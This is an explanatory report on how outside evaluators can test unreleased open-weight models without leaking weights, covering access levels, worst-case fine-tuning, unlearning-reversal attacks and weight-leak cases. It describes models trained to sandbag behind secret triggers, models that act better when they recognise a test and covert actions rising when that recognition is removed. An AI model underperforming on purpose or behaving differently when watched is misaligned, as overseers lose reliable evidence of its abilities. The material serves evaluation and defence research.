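# How outside evaluators can test unreleased open-weight models without leaking the weights

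## What do outside evaluators get before release, and why are open-weight models a special case?

An AI language model consists mostly of a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model predicts text well. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run, study and alter the model. Many leading developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Some companies do both. OpenAI keeps the weights of its main GPT series private, but it published those of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

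Before a release, a developer may let outside evaluators test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. This is harder for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Anyone will be able to modify the published weights, so evaluators have to find out what the model could do after modification as well as what it does now, which requires deep access. But every form of deep access creates some chance that the weights leak before the developer has decided to publish them.

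### Fine-tuning, helpful-only versions and the people who test

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. A model fresh from its main training only continues text, and developers use fine-tuning to turn it into an assistant that answers some questions and refuses others. Since the refusals come from training, more training can remove them. It can also add skill. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They called the method malicious fine-tuning. Worst-case fine-tuning is the more general term for training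 by testers who want to learn how dangerous a hostile user could make the model.

An easier way to get past refusals is to test a helpful-only version, which the developer makes by leaving out the training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. If the ordinary model won't explain a laboratory procedure, a tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it. Testing the helpful-only version usually settles this. But it doesn't show what the model could learn from a few thousand extra biology examples, so it can't replace worst-case fine-tuning.

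Outside evaluators include government bodies, non-profits, firms and academic groups. The most important here are two government bodies, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The non-profits include METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and SecureBio, which works on biological risk. In its documentation for GPT-5.5 (April 2026), OpenAI lists CAISI, UK AISI and the security firm Irregular as outside evaluators of the model's hacking ability.

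According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most third-party assessments use only public information and public products. When a developer gives assessors more access, it usually does so through a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessors publish.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

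How much a tester can learn depends on what access the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to the model into three levels.

With black-box access, evaluators send text to the model and read its output, which sometimes includes the chain of thought, the working text a model writes before its answer. They can't see the internal computation that produces the output.

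Grey-box access lets evaluators see or use some of the model's internals through an interface. They might see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a black-box tester will probably need thousands of queries to see it, while log-probabilities can show that small chance directly. Evaluators may also fine-tune the model on their own data.

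White-box access gives evaluators full access to the model. They can see its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text) and its gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would change the result). They can also fine-tune it with a loss function of their choice. The loss function is the formula that defines what counts as an error in training, so choosing it lets evaluators decide what the training aims at.

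Charnock and colleagues then define three access levels based on three things evaluators need: depth of access, information and time. They wrote the levels partly to specify what "appropriate" means in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries, checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training), helpful-only versions, chain of thought, safety filters on or off | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, list of safeguards, the developer's statements about its own test results | At least 20 business days |
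| AL2 | AL1 plus grey-box: fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities, control over sampling, responses of the safety filters | AL1 plus settings used in deployment and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | AL2 plus white-box: all activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, direct access to the safety filters | AL2 plus a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

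The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little systemic risk, AL2 for big jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the test results. It gives no separate level for open-weight models, but notes that fine-tuning access is especially valuable when downstream users can modify the model. That rules out AL1 for any open-weight model with meaningful capability. There is also a decent case for AL3, at least when the developer is actually waiting for the results before deciding whether to publish.

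None of the three levels requires the developer to hand over the file. An evaluator can read activations and run custom training on the developer's servers, or at a desk in its offices, without ever holding a copy. In January 2026, however, AL3 was still an idea on paper for closed models: Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to one. (They worked from public information, so an undisclosed case could exist.)

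### What evaluators get in practice

Most outside testing before release appears to be AL1 at best. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) found that third-party evaluators had typically tested model checkpoints through an API, a connection over which one program sends requests to another. For METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (a close relative of the helpful-only kind) and the raw chain of thought, all through an API. That is generous by current standards, but it is still black-box access. Black-box testing tends to miss risks, according to studies cited in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

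Time is the scarcer good. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and UK AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The Substack author miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, lists newer cases:

- For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic launched on February 5, 2026, UK AISI had three working days and CAISI a one-week window. Apollo received its first checkpoint on January 24 and declined to give a formal assessment, because the experiments it had in mind would have taken too long to develop.
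- For GPT-5.5, SecureBio tested two checkpoints over eight days, from April 2 to April 9, 2026.
- For GPT-5, METR received access four weeks before the release of August 7, 2025, and worked on the evaluation for three of them. This is the longest documented window among recent models.

An AI model did the research for that list and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. The list also omits models whose developers disclosed no duration. Still, only the GPT-5 case comes near AL1's 20 business days. The gap matters more for open-weight models because worst-case fine-tuning means gathering data, training, testing, finding out what went wrong and training again. A team probably couldn't do much of that in three working days.

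Some evaluators get deeper access. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), announced in October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, reported that the team had six people and that the model's architecture would stay off limits to them. Other evaluators may not be sure of getting any access. UK AISI tests models before deployment under voluntary agreements. According to The Indian Express, in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (October 2026), the institute had written a month earlier that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

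Very few outsiders get the weights themselves. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), whose authors mostly work at Google or the non-profit OpenMined, reports that many evaluators need direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests, and receive it. Yet it also reports that most evaluators struggle to obtain copies of frontier weights, and that those who succeed tend to have deep relationships with the developer, for instance as its employees. The authors know of no outside evaluator who has received an unencrypted copy of frontier weights in order to keep test questions secret from the developer. That claim covers only copies given for that purpose, so it would still hold if a government institute had held weights for another kind of test. The broader claim, that copies go to people inside or close to the developer, rests on the authors' knowledge of the field,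 not on a survey.

### Why open weights change the problem

Once an open-weight model is published, evaluators can download the weights and run whatever they like on their own machines, which Trask and colleagues call trivial. Thousands of researchers can then do white-box work that a handful of people under contract could never have finished. Secure access therefore matters only in the pre-release window, after a model is finished or nearly finished and before its weights are published. It gives evaluators an earlier answer, though probably a less thorough one than the public will have a few months later.

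Evaluating an open-weight model before release is worth the effort because nobody can undo the publication of its weights. Once the weights are on a public site, other people copy them to machines the developer doesn't control, alter them, and upload the altered versions elsewhere. The developer can delete its own upload but not these copies.

If someone finds a serious problem in a closed model three months after launch, the developer can tighten the filters that screen requests and answers, retrain the model, block the accounts that abuse it, or take the model offline. With published weights, none of these measures affects a copy that somebody has already downloaded, and a user who runs the model at home can leave out the filters because they are separate programs. A late finding can still inform the next release and give governments and companies time to prepare defences. But testers have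 to find the problem before publication for the developer to delay the release, retrain the model without the hazardous data, offer it only through an API, or cancel the release.

Testing in the window is therefore worthwhile only if the developer would act on a bad result and the testers examine something close to the file that the developer publishes. The second condition can be hard to meet. In their taxonomy, Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change considerably during a 20-day test, which can leave evaluators with results for a version that is never released.

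The release of gpt-oss-120b gives an idea of how far developers have gone in involving outside evaluators before release. OpenAI ran the worst-case fine-tuning itself and asked outsiders to review the method. METR (2025), one of the reviewers, lists what it received at the start: an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of a fine-tuned o4-mini, a different OpenAI model. The list does not include access to gpt-oss itself. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

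One possibility specific to open weights is that a biology start-up might heavily retrain the model for its own purposes and publish the result, which a person with few resources could then build on. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model also left out this case.

A review on paper carries almost no risk of a leak, and METR's did lead to better experiments (OpenAI added training data on flawed biology protocols, for example). But the reviewers depended on the developer for every measurement. Outsiders who want to take their own measurements before publication need some way to work with the model itself, and there are four main arrangements for that:

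- In work at the developer's premises, evaluators come to its offices and test the model there on the developer's systems, often with access similar to an employee's.
- Through a remote interface, which goes by the name "research API" in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, evaluators fine-tune or inspect the model from elsewhere while the weights stay on the developer's servers.
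- With a secure enclave, the developer loads the weights, and the evaluator loads the tests, into a hardware-protected computing environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read.
- In a transfer to a government facility, the developer gives a copy of the weights to a public body such as UK AISI or CAISI, which runs the tests on machines under government control.

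## How deep must the testing go?

Most tests for dangerous abilities consist of asking a model questions and grading its answers. For an open-weight model that probably isn't enough, because the people evaluators worry about don't have to use the version the developer published. The argument has four steps:

1. A downloader can change the model. They can train away its refusals, fine-tune it on harmful data, or connect it to tools such as a web browser. OpenAI accepted this in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), where it wrote that testing should include "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".
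2. Changing it is cheap enough that people do it. Wallace and colleagues point to public "uncensored" versions of many open models. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well models withstand such changes, names two low-cost methods: LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the rest alone, and abliteration, which edits the model so that it stops refusing.
3. The changed model can be much more dangerous than the published one. On a set of long-answer questions about creating biological threats, the published gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused. After OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning it scored above the company's approximate baseline for human experts, which was 20%.
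4. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

Testers have to modify the model before release about as far as an attacker could modify it later, so the depth of testing depends on which attacker they have in mind. Wallace and colleagues imagined someone with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who still couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. Most criminals have fewer resources than that, and governments have more.

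Developers haven't always gone this far. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that Meta's published accounts of testing its open-weight Llama 2 and Llama 3 models don't mention any attempt to tamper with the weights.

The main objection is that testers should measure added risk, meaning the gap between the new model and the best one already public. On this view, if people can already download a model that is just as good at troubleshooting virology experiments, publishing another gives an attacker very little, whatever testers manage to make it do. OpenAI gave this gap more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because it couldn't intervene after publication. It found that on most biology tests, some other open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss's score.

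The objection is partly right, but deep testing is still needed. To measure the gap between a new model and older ones, testers need to know the most each can do, and they can only learn that about the new model by modifying it. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing models, so they probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look further ahead than it was. That error is at least on the cautious side, and it is fairly easy to fix because the competing models are public and testing them needs no special security.

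The more serious problem with added risk is that small increases can accumulate. If each new release scores three points above the best public model, ten releases can all pass and still move the frontier by thirty points. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend looking at absolute risk as well. The comparison can also change during testing. Two strong Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out partway through OpenAI's work, and OpenAI added them to the comparison, which made the case for release easier.

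### What each kind of access can answer

The labels black-box, grey-box and white-box don't settle much here, because authors draw the lines in different places. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, class the comparison of a model's safety before and after fine-tuning as light grey-box. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, list fine-tuning among the techniques that ordinary grey-box access does not allow. It is easier to go by what evaluators do to the model:

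- Sampling means sending prompts and reading the answers. It shows what the model does for someone who downloads it and changes nothing. With a helpful-only version it also shows what the model knows once the refusals are gone. It can't show that a dangerous answer is absent, because testers only ever try a tiny share of the possible prompts.
- Log-probabilities show how easily a patient user could get a rare dangerous answer by trying again and again. That matters for an open-weight model, since no company can limit the number of attempts on a private machine.
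- Fine-tuning shows what a downloader could turn the model into.
- Reading activations and gradients can show what the model represents but doesn't write down, for example that it is probably in a test. Tlaie and Farrell add hidden triggers, which can leave a pattern in the gradients. Gradients also make it far quicker to search for prompts that break the model.
- Steering means changing activations while the model runs. Testers can use it to suppress the model's sense of being in a test and see whether its behaviour gets worse.
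- Free modification of the weights covers everything else people do to a model at home, such as pruning (deleting some weights) and quantising (storing them less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine). It answers whether the safeguards survive handling by users who mean no harm.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit, but also lists its advantages over deeper access: auditors don't need to understand the model's internals, the risks are lower, and the results faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice. The last argument is a good one for a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers, but much weaker for an open-weight model, where "in practice" includes every version that downloaders will make.

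Casper and colleagues argue the opposite, and most of their argument would also apply to closed models. Sampling a model's answers can reveal a failure but can hardly show that none exists. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. Inspecting the model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that a flaw is absent. For example, if no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to the user's politics than many sampled conversations.

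They also describe evaluators' need for the developer's fine-tuning code and settings. Fine-tuning a large model well takes carefully chosen settings, which developers often spend weeks or months finding. An outside evaluator who has only the weights may do it badly, making the model look safe. Attackers also start without the settings, but they have no deadline for finding them. An evaluator with three weeks therefore needs the code and settings almost as much as permission to train.

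### What worst-case fine-tuning found in gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b is probably the most detailed public example of a developer attacking its own open-weight model before release. Wallace and colleagues started from a nearly final checkpoint and used reinforcement learning, which rewards desired answers, on OpenAI's own training system. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost 0%, while scores on general science questions held up. They then trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for hacking, using 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

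They compared the results with those of three open models and o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High". In biology, a model at the "High" level would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and trailed it on the others. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although OpenAI had added training data for that skill. In hacking, the extra training raised scores on professional-level challenges only within the margin of error. No model could break through a simulated network without help.

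Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding the browser, and less came from the specialised training data. So an outside tester with a helpful-only version and a browser could probably have found most of the danger through an ordinary API. But the tester wouldn't have known how much was left to find. The fine-tuning was worth doing because it showed that there wasn't much more, at least by these methods.

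Wallace and colleagues estimated that the hacking version of the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer can make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network usually can't.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The training datasets were small, the tools were simple, and some scores were uncertain by several points. OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets by about half before the main training, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might gain something by putting such material back. They doubt that this would bring quick gains, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose training data had not been cut in the same way. The result also covers only one model, tested in mid-2025. *TamperBench*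 puts the best open-weight models only several months behind closed ones, and some developers of closed models have warned that theirs may be crossing dangerous thresholds.

The benchmarks and thresholds used to judge results can also limit what testing shows. According to METR, o3 was already close to the High threshold, having beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in protocols, so much of the reassurance about gpt-oss rested on that one benchmark. METR asked for extra checks on it. An earlier version turned out to have overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected the test and reran all the models. METR also asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on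 most tests, but they can't check how far it was from the High threshold.

OpenAI consulted three outside reviewers: METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the data and methods, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers. The materials listed do not include the weights. Together the reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked highly urgent.

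SecureBio went further and tested the fine-tuned model itself, with automated benchmarks, biological design tasks and manual probing. It found the model generally stronger than DeepSeek R1-0528, which nobody had fine-tuned for the comparison, and less reliable than o3. OpenAI's description of this work names the tests but not the form of access. In any case, OpenAI did the training. If the training had been half-hearted, SecureBio would have accurately measured a model weaker than the one an attacker could make. The only outside check on that step that OpenAI describes was the review on paper by METR, SecureBio and Kang, and METR did its part under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what it published. (METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but it did remove a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper.)

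### What testers miss if they can't train the model

The gpt-oss study doesn't show how wrong a prompt-only test could be, because OpenAI had full access to the model. Che and colleagues measured this on a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They applied eight unlearning methods, which are meant to train particular knowledge out of a model, to remove hazardous biology. Saved copies from different stages of training, plus one model from earlier work, gave them 65 versions. They attacked these with five methods that only change the prompt and six that tamper with activations or weights. They then measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gets about 25%.

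| Version of the model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing removed | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting did best on Che and colleagues' measure of unlearning, which rewards removing the knowledge without damaging the rest of the model. An evaluator who could only send prompts would have scored that version at 28% and reasonably concluded that the biology knowledge was gone. Tampering restored almost all of it. The version in the last row could barely hold a conversation, so its apparent success is misleading. It scored 0.12 on a benchmark of general dialogue, compared with 0.78 for the original model.

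The fine-tuning attacks undid the unlearning with at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. Knowledge that seems to be missing is sometimes only suppressed, and fine-tuning is the most direct way to find out. Evaluators will need to use fine-tuning whenever a developer says it has removed a dangerous subject from an open-weight model.

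Fine-tuning was also a good guide to how well untried prompts would work. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. UK AISI then contributed prompt attacks that most of the team couldn't see, and fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning will therefore usually give testers a cautious estimate, even for users who only prompt the model.

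All of this comes from one small model and mostly from multiple-choice questions. Answering such questions is very different from helping someone in a laboratory. The direction of the result is probably robust, since many other researchers have recovered suppressed abilities by fine-tuning, but the gap could be much larger or smaller in a bigger model.

### When testers hold the weights and still get it wrong

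Access to the weights helps little if testers can't use it well. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave testers the raw weights of five models and asked which were sandbagging, or performing worse in tests than they could. Their study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, was by UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues had run a game of this type on hidden objectives in March 2025. Taylor and colleagues made theirs harder in one respect by letting the opposing side plant harmless models designed to look suspicious.

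The red team trained two of the five models to underperform unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. One, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on nearly everything. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three models were benign, though the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages halfway through their reasoning.

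The testers, a blue team of three or four people, worked in two phases. In the first they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, simple classifiers that score a model's activations for some property, here deception. They weren't allowed to train the models or use gradients. They classified one model out of five correctly. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each of the benign models, and wrote that only Cedar was fit to deploy.

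In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. After they trained on a single correct example of a test task, Cedar's scores jumped, and they raised their estimate that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also came to doubt, correctly, that one of the benign models was sandbagging. But they reversed their one earlier correct judgment, on Oak, because they ran out of time before training it on a hacking example. They ended with two of the five models judged correctly. Taylor and colleagues later found that with a few more training runs the blue team would probably have caught Oak and cleared another benign model.

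The blue team held the weights in both phases, but in one phase it was also allowed to train the models and had some extra hours. This is the best evidence here that having the weights matters less than what evaluators are allowed to do with them. The evidence is thin, because there was only one blue team and ten models, including those in a trial round. Models with a planted trigger may also be easier to unlock than a model that learned to underperform in some other way.

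Training on one correct example from the test in question restored full performance in every sandbagging model. Training against refusals didn't help, and neither did training on examples from tasks where the model wasn't underperforming. Testing a helpful-only version is therefore not enough to rule out sandbagging, because a model can stop refusing and still underperform. If it underperforms only on hacking, testers have to fine-tune it on hacking to notice.

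Taylor and colleagues say that unlocking performance is easier than detecting sandbagging. Training on one example sometimes raised the scores of benign models too, so a jump in scores doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. This matters much less for an open-weight model, because the evaluator mainly wants to know how good the model can get in somebody else's hands. If training on one example makes a benign model better at hacking, anyone who downloads the model can do the same training, so the higher score is the right one to report.

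Testing time matters too. The first phase took four people about a week, and the second took two people about a week. Both were longer than the three working days UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6, but the blue team still didn't get to the runs it needed.

### Models that recognise a test

Another argument for deeper testing concerns how a model behaves rather than how much it can do. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), published with AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, argues that recent models often recognise when they are being tested and may behave better because of it. If so, a clean result from sampling is weaker evidence than it used to be. Apollo Research tests models for deception, so it has an interest in wider access, but its numbers are worth taking seriously.

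In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning that o3 wrote before acting. Cutting the passages where the model speculated that it was in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model wrote that it suspected a test in 0.8% of cases, while tools that read its activations detected signs of unwritten suspicion in 6.5%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to test recognition in two of its models, certain kinds of bad behaviour increased somewhat.

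Apollo Research concludes from this that evaluators need access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, model versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer has steering tools for its own tests, outside evaluators should get equivalent ones.

The o3 experiment is the strongest of these because it changed one thing and measured the effect. It needed less access than the title of Apollo Research's piece suggests. To edit a model's reasoning, testers need an interface that lets them rewrite text partway through an answer, but they don't need to see the model's activations. The experiment shows that ordinary black-box access is too shallow, but not that testers need full access.

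The figures from activations are harder to interpret, because nobody knows the true rate at which the model recognises a test. The 6.5% could be too high or too low. In the sandbagging game the answer was known, and the probes had mixed results. They correctly pointed to deception in one of the sandbagging models on many tasks, but they also gave false alarms on models that merely used many double negatives. The blue team couldn't tell the true alarms from the false ones and mostly ignored them, although Taylor and colleagues think the probes would have improved its guesses somewhat.

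Inspection tools can therefore help evaluators decide where to look, but they are a poor basis for a verdict on their own. Whether evaluators need them before an open-weight release depends on the concern. If the concern is that a criminal will use the model, its ability to recognize tests matters mainly because it might cause the model to underperform, and fine-tuning on the right task is the better remedy. If the concern is that the model will deceive ordinary users who run it unchanged, reading and steering its activations are among the few tools available, and evaluators should expect false alarms.

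### Tests that change the model and tests that don't

For security, the most useful distinction is between tests that need permission to change the weights (write access) and tests that don't. Steering the model and editing its reasoning fall in between, because they alter a single run but leave the stored weights unchanged.

| Test | Access it needs | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and manual attempts to get past refusals | Sampling | No |
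| Estimating how likely a rare dangerous answer is | Log-probabilities | No |
| Searching for prompts that break the model, guided by gradients | Gradients | No |
| Probing for deception or recognition of tests | Activations | No |
| Removing or inserting test-related reasoning | Editing the chain of thought | No |
| Suppressing recognition of tests | Steering activations | No |
| Removing refusals by training | Fine-tuning | Yes |
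| Training on biology or hacking tasks | Fine-tuning, ideally with the developer's recipe | Yes |
| Checking for underperformance with one correct example | Fine-tuning | Yes |
| Checking whether unlearned knowledge comes back | Fine-tuning | Yes |
| Checking whether safeguards survive pruning or quantising | Free modification of the weights | Yes |

Evaluators can learn a lot about the model as published from the tests in the first group, but only those in the second group directly address what a hostile downloader could turn it into. An evaluator with very little time before an open-weight release should probably begin with a helpful-only version and the relevant tools, since those accounted for most of what OpenAI found in biology. The evaluator would then do a small amount of fine-tuning on the tasks that matter most. A full worst-case run can follow if there is time and the developer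 is willing to do the training or hand over the recipe.

Evaluators can have write access to a model without holding a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues describe what they call de facto white-box access, in which evaluators run whatever processes they like on a model but cannot copy its weights. In their list of techniques, this allows every test of the model that full white-box access allows. They add that building an interface flexible and secure enough for this is still an open research problem.

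## What does an early leak cost if the weights will be published anyway?

The developer of an open-weight model has to guard weights that it plans to publish a few weeks later. RAND, an American research organisation, left published models out of its 2024 study of how to protect weights, because securing particular copies of a model has no value once anyone can download it. But a leak before publication may do more harm than ending the developer's exclusivity a few weeks early.

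An early leak would do little harm if the developer were certain to publish this exact file, but then testing it beforehand would be pointless too. If a bad result could still change the plan, nobody knows yet whether the file is safe to publish. RAND mentions that developers might in future protect potentially risky models by default until somebody has assessed them. An open-weight model awaiting release fits that description well.

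### Four kinds of loss

A leak does the most harm when testing would have led the developer to withhold or change the model. Suppose testers find that a little fine-tuning turns the model into a skilled virology assistant, and the developer decides to retrain it without the hazardous data. If the original weights have already leaked, retraining protects nobody, because anyone who wants the virology assistant can fine-tune the original. The harm is roughly the same as if the developer had published the original without testing it.

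Evaluators work with test versions that the developer never intends to publish, and the harm from leaking one is harder to estimate. It depends on how hard the version would be for somebody else to recreate. A helpful-only version of a model that is about to become public is easy to recreate, because downloaders can strip out the refusals themselves. A version that has gone through worst-case fine-tuning may be harder to recreate, because it can contain the results of expert-made training data and a professional training system, which most criminals don't have. A leak would make the finished model available to anyone. For gpt-oss the harm would probably have been small, because the specialised training added little, but OpenAI only knew that after it had done the training.

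A test version can also do harm without leaking. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack. They consider leaks by third parties unlikely overall.

If a model that is fit for release leaks a few weeks early, the losses are mostly commercial, because competitors see it sooner and the launch draws less attention. The leak may also harm the public, since the leaked file could be an early checkpoint that lacks the last round of safety training, and defenders lose a few weeks of preparation. A leak closer to the release date does less damage.

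The remaining loss is trade secrets. An open-weight developer has little reason to worry about its architecture (the structure into which the weights fit), because users need it to run the model and so publication reveals it. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could work out details of a closed model's architecture from log-probabilities. With an open-weight model, this would only reveal those details earlier.

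Unlike the weights, training secrets such as the data mixture, reward design and fine-tuning code stay unpublished unless the developer chooses to release them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), counts 44 ways in which such knowledge could escape. Some of it can be conveyed by a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so protecting computers isn't enough. The report recommends compartmentalisation, or giving each person only the part they need. This is in tension with worst-case fine-tuning, which evaluators do better with the developer's code and settings. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Such leaks would mostly harm the developer, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that in some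 cases they could make dangerous capabilities easier for others to build.

### What has leaked so far

The best-known case is LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released in February 2023. Meta shared the weights only with researchers it said it would approve case by case, according to CyberScoop. Within days someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and the files spread over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. The leaked package included every model in the family, the largest with 65 billion weights, according to the article *Runaway LLaMA*.

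Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company should have known LLaMA would spread (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers had received the weights and whether Meta had considered giving them an API or a restricted environment on its own machines instead. The misuse they could cite three months after the leak was minor. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had built a chatbot from it, which they soon took down because it gave wrong and troubling answers. This is some evidence that the leak of a 2023 model did little harm, but weak evidence about a 2026 model that can troubleshoot laboratory protocols.

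The second case is closer to an open-weight developer's position. Around January 28, 2024, an unknown user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, then confirmed that it was Mistral's. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", according to VentureBeat. To start working with a few customers quickly, Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

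Mensch called it an old model, but The Decoder reported that it beat the company's own Mistral Medium in some tests. Mistral had handed out a quantised, watermarked copy, but neither measure stopped the leak. A machine-learning scientist quoted by VentureBeat said that a good unquantised version was already available. A watermark can at best help a company work out afterwards whose copy leaked. Mensch didn't ask for the files to be taken down, but left a comment under them suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". Developers who routinely publish models may well see the early leak of a releasable one as little more than an embarrassment.

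In the most recent case, people gained access to a restricted model, but there is no report that anyone took its weights. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and limited it to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat were using it that day. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from another company. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the contractor did evaluation work for Anthropic, and the group got in with this person's credentials. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment.

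The group still had access about two weeks later, when Bloomberg published its story. Even so, a developer can cancel a password, but within days no one could control LLaMA or miqu-1-70b. Misconfigured outside test environments also let models under test reach real computer systems in several incidents in 2026.

As far as anyone has reported, none of these three leaks needed a break-in at the developer. Someone who already had access, or who knew such a person, was enough. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed about Mythos, thought the leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. Simple arithmetic supports him. If each person with access has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking a model, 20 people give a total chance of about 2%, and 1,000 people give about 63%. (The 0.1% is invented, and real chances aren't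 independent, because colleagues share passwords and habits.)

These cases don't provide a leak rate. RAND counts one, arguably two, known cases in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, referring to LLaMA and the Mistral model, but nobody has published how many copies developers shared without incident. The known cases also probably miss the most capable thieves, because a government that steals weights keeps quiet instead of posting them on 4chan for attention. None of the three cases involved an outside evaluator testing an open-weight model before release.

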